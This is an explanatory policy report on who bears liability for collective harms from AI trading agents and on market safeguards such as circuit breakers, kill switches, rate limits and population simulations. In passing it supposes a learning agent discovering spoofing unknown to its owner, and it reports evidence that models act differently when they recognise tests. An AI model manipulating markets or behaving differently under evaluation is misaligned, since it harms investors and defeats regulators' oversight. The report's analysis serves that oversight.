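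The rule is also hard to apply to an LLM agent, because nobody writes its prices in advance. Suppose such an agent detects that the order book is nearly empty, writes in its notes that any buyer must be desperate, and sets its price at 10 bitcoin. The model's developer and the agent's principal may not have known about any of this. The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, so a court would have to decide whether the notes count as the principal's knowledge. Mance's test would be easier to apply, because it depends on the price and the circumstances.

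### When an agent's deal binds its principal

U.S. law recognized contracts made by electronic agents before LLM agents existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Act. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

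In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting that countries can copy into their own legislation (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the model law, two parties can agree on how to attribute an agent's actions. If they don't, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

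An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree not to apply this rule. It might have helped the two customers in the Quoine case, who did not expect to pay 250 times the market rate, but a court would still have to decide what B2C2 should have known when its staff were unaware of the trades.

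Human agents also bind their principals, but unlike software, they can be at fault themselves. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) advise against applying the law of agency directly to programs. They use it instead as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to limit an agent's authority and stop it from serving someone else's interests. They also mention Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a price that the airline didn't want to offer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

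Companies can reduce these disputes by agreeing in advance who bears which risk. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of May. But a contract between two traders gives no rights to a company harmed by a crash their agents helped cause.

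### Damage to people outside the deal

#### Negligence

Someone with no contract can sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* predicts that such cases will depend on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions were reasonable. It concludes that existing law can allocate responsibility for harm from AI, although the technology's speed and scale strain it.

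If the agents of a hundred firms together cause a crash, each firm that tested its own agent and gave it an ordinary loss limit has probably taken reasonable care. Common practice is not a complete defence, however, because courts can find a whole industry careless. In a 1932 American case, the owners of two tugboats were liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried radios at the time. After several well-documented crashes caused by similar loss limits, a court might likewise find firms careless for not testing their agents together, even if few firms did so.

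The victims would then face a second obstacle. English and American courts rarely make a careless person pay for a stranger's purely financial losses, partly because the number of claims could be unlimited. A crash gives courts a further reason for caution, since trading losses are transfers from sellers to buyers, and firms that had to repay every seller could owe far more than the crash cost society.

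#### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness if the product was defective. The EU's new directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI systems. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. They can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

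These rules suit interacting agents better than the older ones did. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business use, or loss of private data. A patient injured because agents' calls jammed a hospital's phone lines might have a claim if one of the agents was defective. Investors who lost money in a market crash and drivers who overpaid for petrol would not, because their losses are purely financial.

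#### Market abuse

US law on market manipulation generally requires intent or at least recklessness. In Navinder Sarao's spoofing case, prosecutors could point to a program built to spoof. A learning agent rewarded for profit might discover spoofing without its owner's knowledge, and it would then be hard to find a person who had the necessary intent.

The EU and the UK are stricter, because their regulators can treat orders that give a misleading impression of supply or demand as manipulation without proving intent. Criminal penalties still generally require a guilty state of mind. The regulators' standard would cover the accidental spoofer but not the hundred firms, whose agents placed genuine orders to sell.

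Regulators can also punish poor controls. In 2024, UK authorities fined Citigroup £61.6 million over a mistaken share order it placed in May 2022. They could do this because one bank's safeguards had failed, whereas each of the hundred firms might pass an inspection.

### Who should pay for a crash caused by a hundred firms

Most proposals for closing these gaps do not require proof of intent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors whom Desai and Riedl cite, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions and want courts to judge them by objective standards such as reasonable care or strict liability. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, backed by compulsory insurance, but the European Commission did not adopt that plan.

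To compare the options, suppose each of the hundred firms could keep its agent out of the selling at a cost of £2 million, for instance by holding more cash. If *n* agents sell, the damage is *n*² × £50,000. The last two columns show the outcome if each firm chooses whatever is cheapest for itself.

| Rule | One firm's saving if it alone stays out | Agents that still sell | Damage plus precautions |
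|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with no firm found careless | £0 | 100 | £500 million |
| Liability by share of the market | £0.1 million | 100 | £500 million |
| Liability by share of the selling | £5 million | 40 | £200 million |
| Strict liability for the damage each agent added | £9.95 million | 20 | £180 million |

#### Strict liability for deployers

The last row has the lowest total cost, because each firm pays for all the damage it could have prevented. But if all hundred agents sold, the firms would owe £995 million for £500 million of damage, and courts don't normally award victims more than they lost. A regulator could collect the money as a levy instead, if it could estimate how much each agent added to the damage.

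Strict liability would also miss firms that stopped buying, as some did in the flash crash of 2010, because it is hard to sue someone for not making an offer. If firms feared liability for any trade during a crash, they would have another reason to withdraw their agents early, which would make the crash worse.

#### Liability by market share

California's Supreme Court introduced market-share liability in 1980 for victims of DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken decades earlier. Some of their daughters developed cancer but couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed them to claim damages from the main manufacturers in proportion to each one's sales.

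That solved a problem of missing evidence, which is not the main difficulty in a crash, because exchanges record who sold and how much. If the hundred firms paid according to their size, a firm that kept its agent out would still pay almost £5 million for what the others did. The precaution would cost it £2 million and reduce its payment by about £100,000.

Splitting the bill according to each agent's share of the selling works much better. In the example it removes £300 million of the £500 million cost, only £20 million less than the best result. But a pension fund that had to sell that morning to pay its members would owe as much as a firm whose reckless agent sold the same amount.

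#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance pays victims when a liable firm has no money, but a court or a law must first make the firm liable. Insurers could also charge less to cover agents that have passed tests with other firms' agents.

Crashes are difficult to insure because the claims arrive together. Suppose each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance each year of owing £5 million. If the firms' risks were independent, an insurer covering all of them would pay £5 million in an average year and almost never more than £20 million. If all the claims came from the same crash, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £500 million in the remaining year. The average is the same, but the insurer would have to keep £500 million available or buy cover from other insurers. Capping payouts would make the policies affordable but leave victims of the largest crashes without full compensation.

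#### Registration of agents

A public register could list every agent with the person or firm responsible for it. It would help little in the case of the hundred firms, because exchanges already know whose account placed each order. It would help more with shopping or calling agents whose owners are hard to find. A victim could identify whom to sue, but would still have to prove fault and causation unless lawmakers also adopted one of the other rules.

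## Market-wide safeguards and how well they work

Victims of a collective harm have trouble recovering their losses, so exchanges, marketplaces and regulators try to prevent such harm or stop it early. Stock markets have used automatic limits and halts for decades, but in most other markets where agents trade, no one is able to halt trading.

### Why tests of single agents miss the problem

Suppose a regulator tests every trading agent before allowing it to trade. Each agent sells some shares when prices fall, and its sales push the price down another 0.01% for every 1% fall. Each agent therefore adds 0.01 to *g*, the term used for the flash crash to mean the further fall that a 1% fall triggers. An initial 1% fall leads to a total fall of 1/(1 − *g*)%.

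| Agents in the market | *g* | What a 1% fall grows to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | no limit until new buyers arrive |

The hundredth agent gets the same test result as the first. One common test replays recorded prices, which don't react to the agent's sales, so it doesn't reveal even the 0.01% effect.

The regulator could cap each agent's effect on the price, but the right cap depends on how many agents there are. To keep a 1% fall from growing past 2%, it could allow each of 50 agents an effect of 0.01, but each of 500 agents only 0.001. Reid and colleagues point out more generally that such failures can't be broken down into the failures of individual agents, so governance should address the whole system.

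### Limits and halts on stock exchanges

US share trading has three layers of protection.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Who operates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | A firm's order is too large or oddly priced, or its total exposure is too high | Brokers | Reasonable orders from many firms that add up |
| Price bands | A share moves too far from its average price over the last five minutes | Exchanges | Steady falls, and links between shares |
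| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Exchanges | Crashes in single shares or in other markets |

Pre-trade limits work best against ordinary faults. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. A US rule adopted in 2010 already required automatic checks on orders, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million because its checks were inadequate. A working limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the program much sooner. But such a limit probably would not have stopped Waddell & Reed's sale in the flash crash, because the company owned the shares it was hedging and its program sold in small pieces.

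Price bands have applied to individual US shares since 2013. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the last five minutes, and for most others it is 10%. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. This prevents trades like the one-cent ones of 2010. A slower fall can still do a lot of damage, because the band moves with the price. A share that loses 4% every five minutes stays within its band and is down 22% after half an hour.

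A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 2010 crash would have triggered the first halt under these rules because the index fell by more than 8%. At the time, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading.

#### More than a thousand halts in one morning

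On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US share prices plunged when the market opened. The price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, an average of nearly three each. Most of the pauses were in the funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares.

Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund is cheaper, they buy it and sell the shares. That morning, trading in many shares had paused or not yet opened, so arbitrageurs couldn't tell what the funds were worth or hedge their purchases, and many stopped buying. The funds then fell much further than the shares they held, which triggered more pauses. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 26% at its low, while SPY, which tracks the same index, fell by about 8%.

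The index never reached the 7% threshold, partly because it still used the previous Friday's prices for shares that hadn't opened. Each pause followed the rules, but earlier pauses helped cause later ones. Exchanges have since changed how paused shares reopen, but the episode shows that safeguards can create feedback loops, especially when they stop trading in one market but not in a closely linked one.

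#### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m., and trading paused. About six minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7%. On 7 January it hit the 5% threshold 12 minutes after the market opened, and the 7% threshold a minute or two after the pause ended. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

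The second threshold gave investors a reason to sell quickly. Another 2% fall would halt trading until the next morning, so anyone who might need cash that day was safer selling immediately. Each sale pushed the market closer to the threshold and gave others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect, and its logic is similar to that of the run on the investment fund. The thresholds were also poorly chosen for China, where 5% moves had been common during the previous year. They were two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first and second US thresholds.

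China's experience is weaker evidence against circuit breakers than it looks. Many investors already wanted to sell because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also kept falling after the circuit breaker was removed, losing roughly another tenth by the end of January.

#### Do halts calm markets?

The present US thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered four halts.

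| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. Its members ran the system they were reviewing, but prices were reasonably consistent with their conclusions. The index never reached the 13% threshold, though it closed below the 7% level on three of the four days. Investors therefore had time to think during the halts but were not persuaded that shares were cheap.

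*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and co-authors, presents a model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold for a trading halt, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's data on US markets support this. It also finds that a halt can leave investors worse off overall when it stops them from sharing risks, but can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

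The evidence that pauses work is strongest for short ones that interrupt a fast feedback loop, such as the five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010. Pauses do much less to prevent herding. If a thousand agents are selling because they share a model and a risk limit, they will still try to sell after a 15-minute pause. AI agents could also strengthen the magnet effect, because the thresholds that trigger a pause are public and an agent can work out faster than a person when to sell ahead of them.

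### A kill switch for trading agents

In her June speech, Breeden said the Bank of England and its partners were considering emergency measures, such as a kill switch, that could restrict or halt trading across the whole market if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Market-wide measures would be a large change for London, where the stock exchange has relied on pausing trading in individual shares. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

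An ordinary circuit breaker responds to a price, which a computer can check instantly, but a switch meant for faulty AI requires a judgement about why prices are falling. The cause can be hard to establish quickly, because an exchange can see who sent an order but not necessarily which model chose it. The official report on the 2010 flash crash took almost five months.

Switching off only the AI agents could also make a crash worse, because it removes buyers as well as sellers. Suppose agents account for a share *s* of the selling and a share *b* of the waiting buy orders. Without them, selling falls to 1 − *s* of its previous level, but each sale moves the price 1/(1 − *b*) times as far. The new value of *g* is

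*g* × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*)

The switch cuts *g* by half if agents do 80% of the selling and supply 60% of the buy orders, but doubles it if those two percentages are swapped. A regulator would need to know these shares at the moment of the crash, when they may be changing from second to second.

Stopping all traders avoids this problem but has the drawbacks of an ordinary halt. Trading could also move to foreign exchanges or cryptocurrency markets outside the regulator's reach. Dealers in those markets would lose a price they rely on, as some did when trading in sterling futures paused in 2016.

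EU rules already require trading firms to have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, to limit the size and number of their orders, and to test their algorithms. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market supervisors, issued a briefing on supervising algorithmic trading. Firm-level controls would have helped Knight Capital, but a firm can't use them to detect when its orders, though sensible on their own, are adding to everyone else's.

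The Bank of England is also looking for ways to make herding less likely. It is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations that should show which features of an agent's design cause herding, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. As one remedy, they are exploring adding public-policy aims to the agents' objectives, according to The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов и другие риски*. For example, an agent might sell more slowly when the market is short of buyers. That would sometimes cost its client money, so firms would have little reason to adopt such an objective unless their competitors had to as well.

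### Rules for the firms that use agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on controls inside each firm. Its non-binding draft guidelines from June 2026 suggested that people approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, and that firms might treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

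The final version, published in October, contains 12 practices. Firms should define when an agent must ask for approval, and supervise it more closely if its work is important, risky, complex or hard to explain. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped the idea of synthetic employees and instead warned that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

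Approval rules are useful against one agent's large mistake, but many small transactions can each fall below the approval limit. Suppose every sale above £1 million needs approval. If 10,000 agents each sell £50,000 of shares, they sell £500 million in total without needing any approval. If the limit is £10,000 instead, staff have to review 10,000 requests at once. At a minute each, that is about 167 hours of work, and a crash would be over well before they finished.

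The Financial Policy Committee's November proposal was more general. The committee wants safeguards to keep pace with the authority and independence firms give their agents, Business Quarter reports. It also noted that it is still undecided who should compensate customers when an automated transaction goes wrong. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle who would measure the combined effect of agents that each have only a little authority.

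According to Legal 500, the FCA has said firms must report significant AI failures and near-misses, although it isn't asking Parliament for new powers yet. Near-miss reports could help with collective harms, because forty reports of agents that almost sold at the same moment would show a pattern that no single firm could see. But the firms would first have to recognise the event as a near-miss, which is hard if their own agents did nothing wrong.

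### Markets with no exchange to halt

No one can pause the whole market for restaurant tables. In their August 2026 report for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers to work out who can take other action. The tiers are based on the rules that any two agents are sure to share. The examples in the table are from earlier sections.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
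|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent | A retailer's two purchasing agents both reorder the same stock | The retailer |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Agents trade on one exchange or in one online marketplace | The operator, and each organisation for its own agents |
| Open environments: no central authority | Shopping agents deal with unknown sellers on the internet | Each organisation for itself, or groups that agree on voluntary standards |

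The retailer can give both purchasing agents the same stock record. A marketplace can set rules and expel anyone who breaks them, but it can't rewrite its members' agents. On the open internet, a safeguard works only if enough people adopt it. The telephone network falls between a marketplace and the open internet, because it has regulators and shared technical standards but also many callers beyond their reach.

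Reid and colleagues add that consumers who run their own agents have no compliance department and can approve any use themselves. Safeguards for these agents therefore have to come mostly from the model's developer or the services the agents use.

#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how often an account can do something. In one common design, each account starts with an allowance of, say, 10 requests and regains one every minute. Its agent can make 10 requests immediately and 60 more over the next hour. The service refuses or delays any requests beyond the allowance.

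Limiting how many requests each agent can send is easy to implement and stops a single runaway agent. But if 10,000 agents respond to the same news, they can send 100,000 requests in a second without exceeding their limits. The service could also cap total traffic, but if it then served requests in order of arrival, agents would compete to be fastest. A lottery would avoid that, as would processing requests in batches, like the batch auctions proposed for share trading. Request limits also slow down legitimate heavy users, such as a clinic that needs to check 200 patients' insurance before lunch.

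Tests with LLM agents are inconclusive, since the benefit of the catch limits in Rehm's simulated fishery could have been due to chance.

Rate limits can apply to prices too. Since 2011, Austrian petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. Ralf Dewenter and Ulrich Heimeshoff compared fuel prices across countries and found that Austria's restrictions on price increases had lowered prices. In theory, the rule could also raise prices, because it prolongs the price war that follows a cut and so discourages stations from cutting. The study predates the spread of pricing software, so it doesn't show how learning agents would respond.

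#### Small fees

A fee per action can make an agent's owner pay costs that would otherwise fall on others. In the courier example, overbooking gains a shop 3 and wastes 4. If the courier charges 1 for each cancelled slot, a shop that cancels four pays 4 and loses 1 overall. Every shop then books one slot and earns 10, and nobody pays the fee.

Per-use fees cost bulk users the most. If every phone call cost an extra cent, a household that makes ten calls a day would pay an extra ten cents a day. A robocaller that needs a million calls to earn $5,000 would pay $10,000, so it would stop. But a charity that calls a million people to warn them about a flood would also pay $10,000.

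In 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging share-trading firms according to how many messages they sent to exchanges, including orders and cancellations. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by about 30%, but the spread between buying and selling prices widened by about 9%. Many of the messages had come from market makers updating their quotes. A fee can discourage useful activity as well as waste, so it works best when applied to something that is almost always wasteful, such as a booking that nobody uses.

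Fees also do little to lower prices that are already too high. A charge for each price change might even help sellers collude, because it makes undercutting more expensive.

#### Verified identity

Rate limits and fees are easy to evade if one person can open a thousand accounts. Verified identities prevent this by linking each agent to its owner. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

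Banks also need a way to verify agents. In November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent that tries to use an account, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He also warned that legitimate agents could speed up a bank run. Better identity checks would help with unauthorised access but not with faster bank runs, because every agent in such a run may have its owner's permission.

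The closest large-scale test of identity checks is caller authentication on the US telephone network, where signed calls are now common but robocall volume has hardly changed. Identity checks also require customers to give up some privacy, and they will wrongly reject some customers. If agents attempt 2 million genuine purchases a day and a check wrongly rejects 1% of them, shops lose 20,000 good orders a day.

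Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade shares to record which algorithm made an investment decision and which one carried it out. This helps investigators trace an order, but it doesn't identify the language model behind an agent. If firms recorded that too, regulators could measure how much of a sell-off came from agents that run on the same model.

#### Model diversity

A regulator could limit the market share of any one model or require firms to keep a backup ready. This would reduce the damage when a popular model makes a mistake or stops working. Outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft disrupted many firms at once, according to the Bank of England's November record. The UK can set standards for suppliers that the financial system depends on. In April, a Treasury minister told Parliament that the government expected to decide on the first such suppliers by the end of 2026,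 according to Bruce.

Diversity is less effective against herding. In Kohli's model, even a very large number of providers would only cut the correlation between agents' views from 0.49 to 0.29. Swings in the average view scale with the square root of that correlation, so they would shrink by only about 23%. Varied risk limits did more to reduce the worst market falls. Using different models also did not reliably prevent high prices in Lee's pricing experiment.

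Members of the AI Consortium, an advisory group run by the Bank of England and FCA, note in the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause operational failures at several firms at once, even if their models differ. They suggest that firms use predefined circuit breakers for some of the riskiest systems. Keeping a second model ready costs money, and a firm that has to switch to its second-best model may serve its customers worse.

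#### Simulating a whole population

The most direct way to find collective harm is to test many agents together before they trade in a real market. A tester builds a simulated exchange, fills it with agents in realistic proportions, creates a shock such as a sudden 3% fall in price, and measures how far the agents' reactions move it. The tester then repeats the test with different mixes of agents and fewer buyers.

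Testers need to simulate many days to detect rare crashes. If a crash happens on one simulated day in 1,000, a tester who runs 300 days has a 74% chance of seeing none. To be 95% sure that crashes happen on fewer than one day in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 days without one. With 1,000 LLM agents that each make 50 decisions a day, this takes 150 million decisions. At one cent per decision, the test costs $1.5 million, which a central bank can afford but a small marketplace can't.

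The result also goes out of date when firms change their models. Breeden said that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months by 2024, and perhaps faster now. According to The Business Times, she also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life. An agent that recognises a simulation may act more cautiously than it would with real money.

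Researchers have used small simulations of this kind to find collusion, runs and herding, but nobody has shown that one predicted a real crash. They may be more useful for comparing safeguards. A regulator could run the same agents through the same shock and compare a five-second pause with a 15-minute halt, or thresholds of 5% and 7% with thresholds of 7% and 13%. China learned the effects of the lower thresholds by using them in a live market.
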